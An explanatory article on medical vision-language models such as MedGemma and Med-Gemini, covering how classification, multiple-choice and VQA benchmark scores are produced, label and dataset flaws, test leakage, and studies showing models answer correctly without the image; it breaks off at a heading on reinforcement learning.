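# Why medical AI models that score well on classification still write unreliable free text

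## Medical vision-language models and the two kinds of test they take

A medical vision-language model is an AI model, trained or adapted on medical data, that takes medical images and text as input and produces text. For example, a doctor can give it a chest X-ray and a question and get a written answer. Developers hope to use these models to draft radiology reports, explain images to clinicians and describe findings in language patients can understand.

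Most of the tests require much less than a written report. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), in which Andrew Sellergren and colleagues at Google describe a family of open medical models, lists eleven sets of test cases with medical images. Ten require a label, a choice among options or a short answer, and one requires a written report. In *Fine-Tuning MedGemma for Clinical Captioning to Enhance Multimodal RAG over Malaysia CPGs* (2025), Lee, Abdul Halim and Goh found that evaluation in the wider literature has also centred on discrete labels and short-form answers.

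### From picture to text

The models discussed here have two main parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), and a language decoder uses those vectors and the user's words to generate the answer.

The encoder in MedGemma 1 is MedSigLIP, a network with about 400 million parameters (numbers adjusted during training). Software resizes each image to 896 by 896 pixels. The encoder then converts it into 256 vectors, according to Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*. If the vectors were arranged in a 16-by-16 grid, each would correspond to a square of 56 by 56 pixels, but only roughly, because the encoder mixes information from across the image.

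An encoder of this type learns from images paired with text. Training moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from the vectors of other captions. Google further trained SigLIP, a general-purpose encoder, on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs. About 32.6 million of the images were small patches of microscope slides, and about 635,000 were other kinds of medical image.

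The decoder is a language model. MedGemma 1 uses Gemma 3, a general-purpose model that is therefore its base model, and the decoder handles the 256 image vectors much as it handles the words of the prompt. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 262,000. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. For an image v, a prompt q and an answer of T tokens, the probability of the whole answer is

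p(y₁, …, y_T | v, q) = p(y₁ | v, q) × p(y₂ | y₁, v, q) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}, v, q)

In its medical tests of MedGemma, Google set the sampling temperature to zero, so the decoder always chose the most likely next token. Each token's probability depends on the image and on all the words already written, which grow in number as the text gets longer. The procedure does not include a step that checks finished sentences against the image.

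Developers can change the encoder or the decoder without changing the other. For the next version, Google froze the encoder and trained only the decoder further, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). A classifier that uses only the encoder's vectors would give the same results with either version, however much the text they wrote differed.

### Three ways to get an answer

A published score for "the model" may come from any of three set-ups, and they exercise different amounts of it.

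A developer can leave the decoder out altogether. The encoder supplies a single vector z for each image, and the developer fits a logistic regression to a set of labelled images:

p(condition | image) = σ(w·z + b)

Here σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the fitting sets the weights w and the offset b. Researchers call this a linear probe. Google Research's *MedGemma* describes a variant that needs no labelled images. The software compares the image's vector with the vectors of the label texts and gives the nearest label the highest score. Both methods produce a number for each condition without writing any text.

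Alternatively, the whole model runs, but the prompt limits its answer to a label. In Google's skin test, the model receives a photograph and the names of four conditions, one of which is correct. In its retina test, the model chooses among five grades of diabetic eye disease. The decoder generates text in these tests, but only one or a few tokens count. The *MedGemma Technical Report* acknowledges that this method may perform worse than a classifier trained on the vectors.

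When the model writes free text, the same decoder works the same way, but it has no list of options and, in MedGemma 1, can produce up to 8,192 tokens. The model must decide what to mention as well as what to say about it. Google advises developers to use MedSigLIP for classifying images and MedGemma for applications that involve generating text. Free text is therefore a large part of MedGemma's intended use, but it is the use the tests cover least.

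### One chest X-ray, four tasks

An example from the *MedGemma Technical Report* shows how much the tasks differ. A radiologist summarized a chest X-ray as showing consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air) in the lower left lung, a small to medium pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on the left, and similar but lesser findings on the right.

Classification means assigning an image one or more labels from a fixed list. Google's chest X-ray tests often use five: atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation, edema and pleural effusion. For this image, the right answer would be yes to consolidation and effusion and, since the radiologist mentions none of the others, presumably no to the rest. Five yes-or-no decisions allow 32 possible answers. The labels don't record which side a finding is on or how large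 it is, so a model that detected the fluid on the right but missed the larger amount on the left would still get full marks.

Visual question answering, or VQA, means answering a question about an image. Closed questions have a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no for "Is there a pleural effusion?" For an open question, such as "What abnormality does the lower left lung show?", the model has to produce the word "consolidation" itself. The question still narrows the task by specifying where to look and what kind of thing to name. Some systems narrow it further by collecting every answer in the training data and choosing among them. The *MedGemma Technical Report* excludes such systems from its comparison because they turn an open question back into classification.

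Report generation means writing the findings and impression of an imaging study as free text. The findings describe what the image shows, and the impression gives the conclusions the referring doctor will act on. To match even the radiologist's short summary, a model has to state two abnormalities on each side, place the consolidation in the lower lung, give the size of the left effusion and say which side is worse. It also has to avoid adding anything untrue, and no prompt specifies which of these points matter.

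MedGemma 4B, the smallest model in the family, was given this X-ray and asked to describe it briefly and name the most likely condition. It reported an opacity in the lower left lung and suggested "a possible pleural effusion or consolidation". Both labels were correct, but the model offered them as alternatives when the patient had both. It also wrote that "The right lung appears relatively clear", although the radiologist had found disease on that side too. The word "relatively" might allow for the lesser findings there, but the sentence would mislead a doctor who wanted to know whether one lung or both were affected. The five labels could not capture this error because they do not distinguish left from right.

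Length alone makes the written task harder. If a model got each statement right 95% of the time and its mistakes were independent, a ten-statement report would be error-free about 60% of the time. Real mistakes are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a model can be accurate on individual labels and still often make errors in full reports.

### Hallucination, omission and visual grounding

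A hallucination is a statement in the output that the image, the patient record or medical knowledge does not support. Lee and colleagues define it almost the same way, as output that is not grounded in the images provided or that contradicts established knowledge. The claim of a clear right lung may be a hallucination. An omission is a relevant finding that the output leaves out.

Another X-ray in the *MedGemma Technical Report* shows omissions more plainly. The radiologist saw a left hydropneumothorax, which is air and fluid together in the space around the lung, and several nodules in the right lung that looked very much like metastases. MedGemma's description got the air and the side right, but it left out the fluid, mentioned only one possible nodule, and did not suggest cancer. A classifier with "pneumothorax" on its list would have scored a correct answer on this patient, while the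 suspected metastases, perhaps the most serious finding, would have gone unrecorded.

The same description mentions a chest tube that does not appear in the radiologist's impression. This omission does not prove that the tube is a hallucination, because an impression is selective and a radiologist may well leave out a tube that the treating team put in. Only the image can show whether the tube is there, which is a problem for any grading method that compares one text with another.

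Fixed-answer tests mostly hide these two kinds of error. The question already sets the subject of the answer, so the model can't leave that subject out or add a false remark about something else, and the only error it can still make is choosing the wrong answer.

Visual grounding is the degree to which an answer depends on what the image shows. (The term can also mean drawing a box around a finding, which is a different skill.) An answer can be correct without being grounded. For example, a model may correctly answer "yes" to a question about an effusion without using the image, because the answer to such questions is usually "yes". The answer then comes from a language prior, which is what the model predicts the text will be before it takes the image into account.

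### The models

The name Med-PaLM covers both text models and an image model, which causes confusion. Med-PaLM (December 2022) and Med-PaLM 2 (2023) are Google language models for medical questions, and they accept only text. Med-PaLM M (July 2023) is a separate Google model that also accepts images; the M stands for multimodal. Lee and colleagues list Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2 among vision-language models without making this distinction. Results for those two models are evidence about medical knowledge and prose, but they have no bearing on how well a model reads images.

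Microsoft developed LLaVA-Med (June 2023) by adapting LLaVA, an open general-purpose vision-language model, with figures and captions from biomedical papers. Google derived Med-Gemini (2024), a family of medical models, from its general-purpose Gemini models. Some versions of Med-Gemini also handle three-dimensional scans and genetic data.

MedGemma 1 appeared in May 2025 as a 4-billion-parameter model that reads images and text and a 27-billion-parameter model that reads only text. A 27-billion-parameter version that also reads images followed in July. *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) announced MedGemma 1.5 on January 13, 2026. This version added support for CT and MRI volumes, whole microscope slides, and comparison of X-rays taken at different times. The encoder still takes only two-dimensional images, so software cuts each volume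 into as many as 85 slices. Each slice becomes 256 vectors, for a maximum of 21,760 per volume.

Google released MedGemma 2 on December 3, 2026 (Mohta and Golden, 2026, *Introducing MedGemma 2*). It builds on Gemma 4 and comes in two sizes, one with about 26 billion parameters and one small enough to run on a phone. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports in *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2 可查病歷、分析醫療影像 手機也能離線執行* (2026) that the training data include ultrasound, electrocardiograms and surgical video alongside the older image types, and that the model can call outside tools to search patient records. The test results in that article cover record tasks, clinical calculations and questions about supplied documents, but not the quality of written radiology reports. Google warns that users must check the model's output independently and must not base diagnosis or treatment directly on it.

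### The datasets

Seven public datasets account for many of the scores that developers quote for these models.

| Dataset | Makers and year | Contents | Usual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | MIT and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, 2019 | Chest X-rays with radiologists' reports | Classification and report generation |
| CheXpert | Stanford University, 2019 | Chest X-rays with condition labels | Classification |
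| ChestX-ray14 | US National Institutes of Health, 2017 | Chest X-rays with labels for 14 conditions | Classification |
| VQA-RAD | US National Library of Medicine and collaborators, 2018 | Questions about radiology images | Closed and open VQA |
| SLAKE | Hong Kong Polytechnic University and collaborators, 2021 | Questions about radiology images | Closed and open VQA |
| PathVQA | University of California San Diego, 2020 | Questions about pathology images | Closed and open VQA |
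| MedQA | Di Jin and colleagues, 2021 | Questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam | Multiple choice, text only |

MedQA has no images, so the text-only Med-PaLM models could take it. Google removed PathVQA from MedGemma's training data because of possible quality problems.

MIMIC-CXR matters most for what follows because it supports both kinds of test. Researchers can ask a model which conditions an X-ray from this collection shows, and they can also ask it to write the report and compare that with the radiologist's. Labels are much easier to grade than reports, so a developer choosing a model will usually have many label scores and few or no measurements of prose. The developer therefore needs to know how much a high score on fixed answers reveals about the quality of the same model's free text.

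## How classification and question-answering scores are produced

The *MedGemma Technical Report* gives two scores for how well MedGemma 4B detects the same five conditions in chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model scored 88.9 on one set of test images and 40.5 on another, even though the questions were the same. Following a score from the radiologist's report to the final number helps explain the gap.

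### Turning reports into labels

The labels in MIMIC-CXR come from the text of the radiologists' reports, not from a new reading of the images. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, ran two rule-based programs, NegBio and CheXpert, over the text. The CheXpert program shares its name with the Stanford dataset it was written for. The programs used only the impression section in the 83% of reports that had one, and the findings or the last section in the rest.

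*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar, Ko and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that searches the text for mentions of 14 observations and uses the surrounding words to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. The program then combines the mentions of each observation into one label. The label is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if all are negative. An observation that is never mentioned is left blank.

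Labeling software has difficulty with hedged sentences. In one report that Johnson and colleagues reproduce, the radiologist wrote "If any, there is a small right pleural effusion", and the label for effusion is positive. The radiologist also wrote that some opacities "could be due to atelectasis", and the label for atelectasis is uncertain. When a radiologist checked the CheXpert program against 687 reports, its F1 scores for finding mentions of effusion and atelectasis were 0.97 and 0.94 (F1 is defined below; 1 is perfect). Its scores for recognizing uncertainty were only 0.51 for effusion, 0.40 for atelectasis and 0.21 for edema. The program also misses some findings that are stated without hedging. *CheXbert* (2020), which presents a labeler built on a language model, gives the example of a "mildly enlarged heart" that CheXpert left blank for cardiomegaly.

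Google later corrected some of these labels. Yang, Xu, Sellergren and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini*, used Med-PaLM 2 to reread reports and flag labels that looked wrong. Three radiologists reviewed the 1,378 flagged labels, and a fourth decided the few on which all three differed. The original label was right in only 19% of these cases, but this figure is weak evidence about the rest of the collection because the reviewers saw only suspicious labels. The reviewers judged what each report stated, so a "radiologist-adjudicated" label reflects the report more accurately but still omits an effusion that the reporting radiologist overlooked.

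### Findings that nobody mentioned

The test's designers then choose which conditions to include. Google's MIMIC-CXR tests use five of the 14 observations and leave out pneumothorax and lung lesions. In the earlier case of hydropneumothorax with lung nodules, such a test would score the model on the fluid but not on the air or the nodules.

For each of the five, most reports contain no mention at all. Johnson and colleagues counted the labels in the training part of the collection:

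| Condition | Positive | Negative | Uncertain | Not mentioned (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 19.8% | 0.4% | 4.3% | 75% |
| Cardiomegaly | 17.2% | 7.0% | 2.6% | 71% |
| Consolidation | 4.6% | 3.5% | 1.3% | 90% |
| Edema | 11.6% | 11.1% | 5.2% | 71% |
| Pleural effusion | 23.3% | 11.9% | 2.3% | 62% |

The last column is what remains after subtracting the other three and the small share of reports on which the two programs disagreed.

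A blank usually means the condition was absent. *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating radiology reports, points out that radiologists often don't write down negative findings, so "unmentioned" and "negative" overlap heavily. But a radiologist may also skip a finding that is real but unimportant. The tester must either exclude blanks or count them as negative.

A tester must also decide whether to drop uncertain labels, count them all as negative or count them all as positive. *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) calls the last two options U-Zeros and U-Ones. Neither is obviously right, because the label depends partly on the radiologist's habits. According to *CLEAR*, more conservative radiologists choose "uncertain" where the evidence points to "positive".

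### The prompt and the parser

Google asks MedGemma about one condition at a time, for example "Is there atelectasis in this image?" It lets the model write out an argument first and tells it to finish with "Final Answer:" and a very short answer. For MedGemma 1.5, Google required the response to end in yes or no. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* notes that changing the prompt sometimes affected scores significantly.

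Developers therefore try several prompts before the final test. Yang and colleagues compared separate yes-or-no questions with a single question listing all the conditions. Med-Gemini scored higher on validation data with separate questions, so they used those. They also wrote different prompts for Med-Gemini and for Gemini Ultra, the general-purpose model they compared it with. This is reasonable for finding out what each model can do, but a user who words the question differently may get a different result.

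Software then turns the text into a score. For chest X-rays, the team cleaned up Med-Gemini's answers and matched them against "yes" and "no". For retinal photographs, they searched the output for keywords such as "hemorrhage". That works for a model whose training captions named only the lesions that were present. If a model wrote "no hemorrhage", a plain keyword search would wrongly count it as a hemorrhage.

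The parser extracts only the final answer, so MedGemma could write three sentences of argument, each containing a false statement, and still get full marks if it finished with a correct "yes".

### Precision, recall and F1

For one condition, a true positive (TP) is an image where the model and the label both say yes. A false positive (FP) is a yes from the model where the label is negative, and a false negative (FN) is a no where the label is positive. Then

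precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Macro F1 is the plain average over K conditions:

macro F1 = (F1₁ + F1₂ + … + F1_K) / K

Developers often multiply F1 scores by 100. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each condition. Each condition has the same weight, however rare it is, so the choice of conditions can change the result a lot. On three conditions from ChestX-ray14, Med-Gemini's F1 was 79.9 for lung opacity, 55.3 for pneumothorax and 5.5 for fracture. Yang and colleagues report a macro F1 of 46.7. Without fracture, the average would have been 67.6.

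The formula for F1 does not include true negatives, so a model gets no credit for correctly answering no, and adding healthy patients to a test can lower its F1 but not raise it. The share of positive cases also determines how high a useless model can score. If a fraction p of the cases is positive, a model that always answers yes has a precision of p, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2p / (1 + p).

The training part of MIMIC-CXR has 45,088 positive labels for atelectasis and 937 negative ones. If a tester leaves out all other cases, 98% of those remaining are positive, and a model that always answers yes gets an F1 of 0.99. Med-Gemini scored 99.8 for atelectasis on MIMIC-CXR without the unmentioned cases, and 49.7 on CheXpert, where Google counted unmentioned findings as negative. The CheXpert images come from a different hospital, and the test images may not have the same proportions as the training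 images, so the treatment of unmentioned findings may not explain the whole difference. Still, 99.8 is weak evidence that the model can recognize atelectasis.

Researchers often score image encoders with a different measure, the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the condition gets a higher number than a randomly chosen image without it. The AUC does not depend on the share of positive cases, so MedSigLIP's average AUC of 0.844 over 13 chest X-ray findings can't be compared directly with a macro F1.

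### Why MedGemma 4B scored both 88.9 and 40.5

MedGemma's score of 88.9 comes from what Google calls the Med-Gemini test set, which has 1,532 examples with the radiologist-adjudicated labels. Google left out every unmentioned or uncertain finding. The score of 40.5 comes from the MAIRA test set, named after a report-writing model whose developers selected the cases. It has 2,461 examples with the original software labels, and unmentioned and uncertain findings count as negative.

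Other models show the same pattern:

| Model | Med-Gemini test set | MAIRA test set |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 88.9 | 40.5 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 89.5 | 41.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 81.2 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 | 31.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.4 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0 | 39.4 |

The two MedGemma reports give both scores for ten models in all, and each model lost between 45 and 55 points. A fall that large and uniform must come mainly from the tests. The ranking also changes, with Gemini 3 Flash ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on the Med-Gemini test set but behind it on the MAIRA test set.

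The cases, the source of the labels and the treatment of missing findings all differ, so the published scores don't show how much each contributed. In an invented example that isolates the treatment of missing findings, radiologists reported an effusion on 100 of 1,000 X-rays, ruled one out on 150, and did not mention effusion on the other 750. A model answers yes for 95 of the 100 X-rays with a reported effusion, 10 of the 150 where it was ruled out, and 150 of the 750 where it was not mentioned.

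If the tester leaves out the 750 unmentioned cases, there are 95 true positives, 10 false positives and 5 false negatives:

precision = 95/105 = 0.90, recall = 95/100 = 0.95, F1 = 190/205 = 0.93

If the tester counts the 750 as negative, there are 150 more false positives:

precision = 95/255 = 0.37, recall = 95/100 = 0.95, F1 = 190/355 = 0.54

The model gave the same 1,000 answers both times. The example assumes that its answer is yes more often when the radiologist did not mention effusion (20%) than when the radiologist ruled it out (7%). This seems plausible, because radiologists may be more likely to rule out effusion explicitly when the image is clearer. But even if the rate were 7% in both groups, F1 would still drop, to about 0.75.

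A tester can leave out the 750 X-rays only because radiologists have already written the reports. A model that drafts the report doesn't have a radiologist's report to work from, so it must decide whether each of the 1,000 X-rays shows an effusion. In the example, 255 of its drafts would report an effusion, including 160 for X-rays where the radiologist had not reported one. When a finding is rarer, such false alarms tend to make up a larger share of the drafts that report it.

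The MAIRA test set is therefore closer to the real task of writing reports. It is probably too harsh in one respect, because some of the 160 effusions may be real ones that the radiologist thought too small to mention, and the score still counts them as errors.

### Multiple choice

Random guessing among k options gives an expected accuracy of 1/k, which is 25% for the four options in Google's skin test and 20% for the five grades in its retina test. A model can score lower if it keeps choosing an answer that is rarely correct. Gemma 3 4B scored 14.4% on the retina test.

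The choice of wrong options matters at least as much as their number. The skin test has images from 1,996 patients with 136 different conditions. Google drew the three wrong options for each question at random. Suppose that five of the 135 wrong conditions look enough like the right one to confuse a doctor. If every condition is equally likely to come up, the probability that at least one lookalike is among the three wrong options is

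1 − (130 × 129 × 128) / (135 × 134 × 133) ≈ 0.11

Nearly nine questions in ten would then contain no lookalike. Google's sample question does contain one, since it offers both granuloma annulare and erythema annulare centrifugum, which are ring-shaped rashes, but it also offers an ordinary mole. MedGemma 4B's accuracy of 71.8% on this test is well above chance, but it measures how well the model picks a diagnosis from four that are mostly unlike each other. A model that names the condition in free text has to choose among all 136 conditions and any others it knows, so a random guess would be right less than 1% of the time. The wording and order of the options can also change a model's choice, and a model can sometimes find the right option without using the image.

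A yes-or-no answer about an effusion leaves out its side and size, whether the fluid has increased since the last X-ray, and how sure the model is. Developers can write separate questions for some of this. In one test, MedGemma 1.5 received two X-rays taken at different times and had to choose whether a condition had improved, stayed stable or worsened. It averaged 65.7%, against 33% for guessing. When writing a report, the model would have to notice the change without being asked about it.

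Classification scoring handles uncertainty worst. A model that would write "possible small effusion" in free text has to answer yes or no. If the radiologist was also unsure, the MAIRA test set counts a yes as a mistake, and the Med-Gemini test set excludes the case.

### Scoring answers to questions about images

For closed questions in VQA, the usual score is accuracy: the share of answers that match the reference. Open questions need some way to give partial credit, and the common one is token-overlap F1. If the model's answer has m tokens, the reference answer has r tokens, and they share c of them, then

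precision = c/m, recall = c/r, token F1 = 2c / (m + r)

The software computes this for each question and averages the results. Here a token is roughly a word. Three invented answers show how it can go wrong:

| Reference answer | Model's answer | Token F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| right lower lobe | left lower lobe | 0.67 | No |
| right | right heart border | 0.50 | Yes |
| pleural effusion | fluid around lung | 0 | Yes |

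The wrong answer gets the highest score. Some developers report only recall, c/r, which does not penalize extra words and so favours longer answers.

Yang and colleagues also had a radiologist grade Med-Gemini's answers on a three-point scale. The average grade on VQA-RAD questions about X-rays, CT and MRI was 61.9 out of 100, compared with a token F1 of 50.1. The two scores do not cover exactly the same questions, but the gap is consistent with token-overlap scores being too low for some acceptable answers.

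Scoring by token overlap makes changes between model versions hard to interpret. MedGemma 1.5 scored 59.8 on SLAKE, down from 72.3 for MedGemma 1. Google describes this as a minor regression and cautions that the test relies on token overlap with reference answers that follow no standard form. From the score alone, we can't tell whether version 1.5 is worse at reading these images or phrases its answers differently.

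Published results also differ in which questions they include. About 42% of the questions in VQA-RAD are open. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) removes every open question from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA and converts the rest to multiple choice, so its results on these datasets include no free text. Even the open questions are often narrow. That paper quotes one from VQA-RAD, "which side of the heart border is obscured?", which has two likely answers. *PMC-VQA* (2023) counts only 517 possible answers for the 3,515 questions in VQA-RAD, and 224 for SLAKE.

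### Flaws in the question datasets

The official test set of VQA-RAD has 451 questions about 203 images, and Yang and colleagues found that 202 of those images are also in the training set. Fine-tuning on the training set therefore exposes a model to almost every test image. The questions usually differ, but some are paraphrases with the same answer. Google made a new split with no shared images and uses it for MedGemma, but *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) still evaluates models on the standard 451 questions. The overlap does not affect comparisons between models that never trained on VQA-RAD, but it can inflate the scores of models that did. Some questions also cannot be answered from the image supplied, so Google excluded 44 cases from its radiologist's grading.

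SLAKE's main weakness is its size. The English test has 1,061 questions, but they cover only about 96 images, or about 11 questions per image, judging by the counts in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026). If a model misreads one X-ray, it may get several answers wrong together, so the score is less precise than it would be if the questions were independent.

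PathVQA has poor reference answers because its makers generated the questions automatically from textbooks and a digital library. For the question "what does this image show?", the reference answers include "this" and "nice photo of syndactyly" (fused fingers or toes). A model that perfectly described the image whose reference answer is "this" would get almost no credit. Yang and colleagues report Med-Gemini's PathVQA results but advise readers to interpret them cautiously.

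### Test leakage

All three datasets have been public for years, so a model's general training data may have included the test questions. The *MedGemma Technical Report* acknowledges that newer models tend to do better on older tests and that such leakage could be part of the reason.

Xu and colleagues looked for signs that four open models had been trained on their test images. They compared the test images with 1.85 million figures from medical papers, a common source of training data. One encoder found an extremely close match for 19.8% of the SLAKE images, and a stricter one found a match for 4.2%. The researchers inspected all 20 flagged images and found at most one true duplicate. The others showed the same view of a different patient. The models were not consistently more likely to produce the reference answers for flagged images, so this overlap probably did not raise scores noticeably.

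A second method tests whether a model trained on the dataset file itself. A model that did may assign a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in a random order. The researchers compared the published order with 10,000 shuffles. Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, gave SLAKE's published order a clearly higher probability, which suggests that it had seen the test. LLaVA-OneVision, another general-purpose model, appeared to do the same for PathVQA, but so did BLIP-2, an older model with no known training on medical questions. The researchers concluded that the way PathVQA groups its questions had caused the signal. Two other detection methods also failed when checked with BLIP-2.

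Xu and colleagues found no sign of leakage in VQA-RAD and recommend it as the safest of the three datasets. They tested whether models had already seen the data in general training. The official split has a separate fault, which is that its training and test sets share images, and this matters when a developer fine-tunes a model on VQA-RAD. A VQA-RAD score is trustworthy only if the model had not already seen the data and the split has no shared images.

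MedGemma 4B was not part of the main comparison, but the researchers tested it on a public copy of OmniMedVQA, another set of medical image questions. MedGemma and the four other models favored the published order, but BLIP-2 did not. The evidence was weakest for MedGemma and did not pass the strictest statistical correction. The audit covered only open models, so it does not settle the question for Gemini and OpenAI's o3, whose SLAKE and VQA-RAD scores Google reports next to MedGemma's.

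## Correct answers that do not depend on the image

A model may answer a test question correctly without the image, even if it has never seen the question before. For example, the VQA-RAD question about which side of the heart border is obscured implies that one side is. Exam questions often include a short case history, which can be enough to answer them. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that learns that pneumonia usually goes with fever and a productive cough, and so names the disease without interpreting the X-ray. The answer options can also help, because test writers choose wrong options to suit the right one.

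The model should estimate p(answer | v, q), where v is the image and q is the question. If the right option is already likely under p(answer | q), a correct answer is weak evidence that the image made any difference. Doctors also use case histories, so it is reasonable for a model to use the text, but it is a problem when a developer treats the score as a measure of how well the model reads images.

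### Taking the image away

The simplest check is to ask the same questions with and without the image. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* They used 60 five-option questions from the Italian state exam for doctors, all of which explicitly required the image, and then replaced every image with the same blank placeholder. Each model answered the set ten times.

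| Model | Real image | Blank image | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 |

Felizzi and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's large fall as evidence that it has the strongest visual grounding of the four. But they note that it fell largely because it refused to answer when the image was missing. The scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer, although refusing is what a doctor would want. The fall therefore reflects both how much the model uses images and how willing it is to guess.

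The differences among the other three models are too small to rank them. Gemini's 2.4 points amount to between one and two questions out of 60, and the confidence intervals extend about seven to eleven points either side. All three clearly stayed far above the 20% expected from guessing. They may have reasoned well from the case histories, or they may have seen the exam in training, which the researchers did not test.

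Gu and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran a larger set of stress tests on six models, using questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. When the images were removed, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions. Clinicians who reviewed both sets judged that most of the JAMA questions could be solved from the text, so the small drop there reflects the kind of questions asked more than GPT-5's ability.

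The researchers then narrowed the NEJM set to 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the image. Many had almost no text beyond "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 answered 66.3% correctly with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without images, again because it usually refused to answer.

When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to exactly 20%, which is chance for five options. Its earlier above-chance accuracy must therefore have depended on the original set of options. GPT-5 may have remembered that set from a public copy of the question, or it may have picked up on how test writers build wrong answers around the right one. With the image, the same change raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9% because unrelated options are easy to rule out,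 not because GPT-5 read the images better.

In another version, the researchers replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", the appropriate answer for a model without the image. GPT-5's accuracy rose to 42.9%. A rise of about five points would be expected if the model ignored "Unknown" and guessed among four options instead of five.

*The Illusion of Readiness* appears to be the preprint of *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*, which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026. The cardiologist Eric Topol (2026) announced the journal version and listed GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models. He concluded "They're not ready", citing faulty reasoning, inappropriate shortcuts and hallucinations. The preprint did not include Claude 3.5, so the journal's figures may differ somewhat from those given here.

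### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a text-only model to answer questions about chest X-rays without seeing them. The model was a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained it on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with every image removed. On a held-out test set, this "super-guesser" beat all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

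The super-guesser had about 573,000 practice questions in the same style as the test, and the radiologists had none. Its result shows that the wording and options of ReXVQA contain enough information for a top score, but not that the other models ignored the X-rays. A developer who fine-tunes an image model on such a dataset therefore cannot tell from the score whether the model learned to read X-rays or learned the question writer's habits.

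For models that do accept images, Asadi and colleagues define a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Four frontier models had average mirage scores (accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them) between 70% and 80% across six general and medical benchmarks. These scores overstate how much the models can work out without images, because lucky guesses count as correct. The researchers' version of VQA-RAD has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that got 75% right with images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 expert-level medical questions with five options, GPT-5.1 got 44% right without images and 65.5% with them, which also gives a mirage score of 67%. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both numbers lowers the ratio to 53%, so about half of GPT-5.1's advantage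 over guessing did not depend on the images.

The researchers also cleaned the benchmarks by deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. Only 26% of MedXpertQA-MM remained, and GPT-5.1 answered 41.1% of those questions correctly. Not all the deleted questions were flawed, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of questions. The cleaning also keeps the questions whose text misleads models, so the remaining set is harder than a fair sample. It is more useful for comparing the three models than for estimating how well any of them reads images.

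### Swapping the image

GPT-4o often detected that an image was missing, but a model gets no such signal when the image is replaced with a wrong one. Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each picture with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers describe this as a collapse, but it is also evidence that the images matter, because a model that did not use them would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero. GPT-5 gave the newly correct answer about half the time, and some of its errors may have occurred because the replacement pictures were harder to interpret.

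Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned such comparisons into measures of visual grounding. They asked each question with the right image, with a plain gray square, and with a random image from the same dataset. From the results they calculated

visual reliance score = accuracy with the right image − accuracy with the random image

blank drop = accuracy with the right image − accuracy with the gray square

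image sensitivity = share of questions on which the random image changes the answer

The visual reliance score is the share of questions a model answers correctly only with the right image, minus the share it answers correctly only with a random one. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, these shares were 26.8% and 14%, giving a score of about 0.13.

Image sensitivity is harder to interpret. If a question asks about an effusion and neither X-ray shows one, a model that examines both carefully will answer no for both. Zafar and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that one model ignored the image in the 60.2% of its answers that stayed the same.

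### What reinforcement learning rewards

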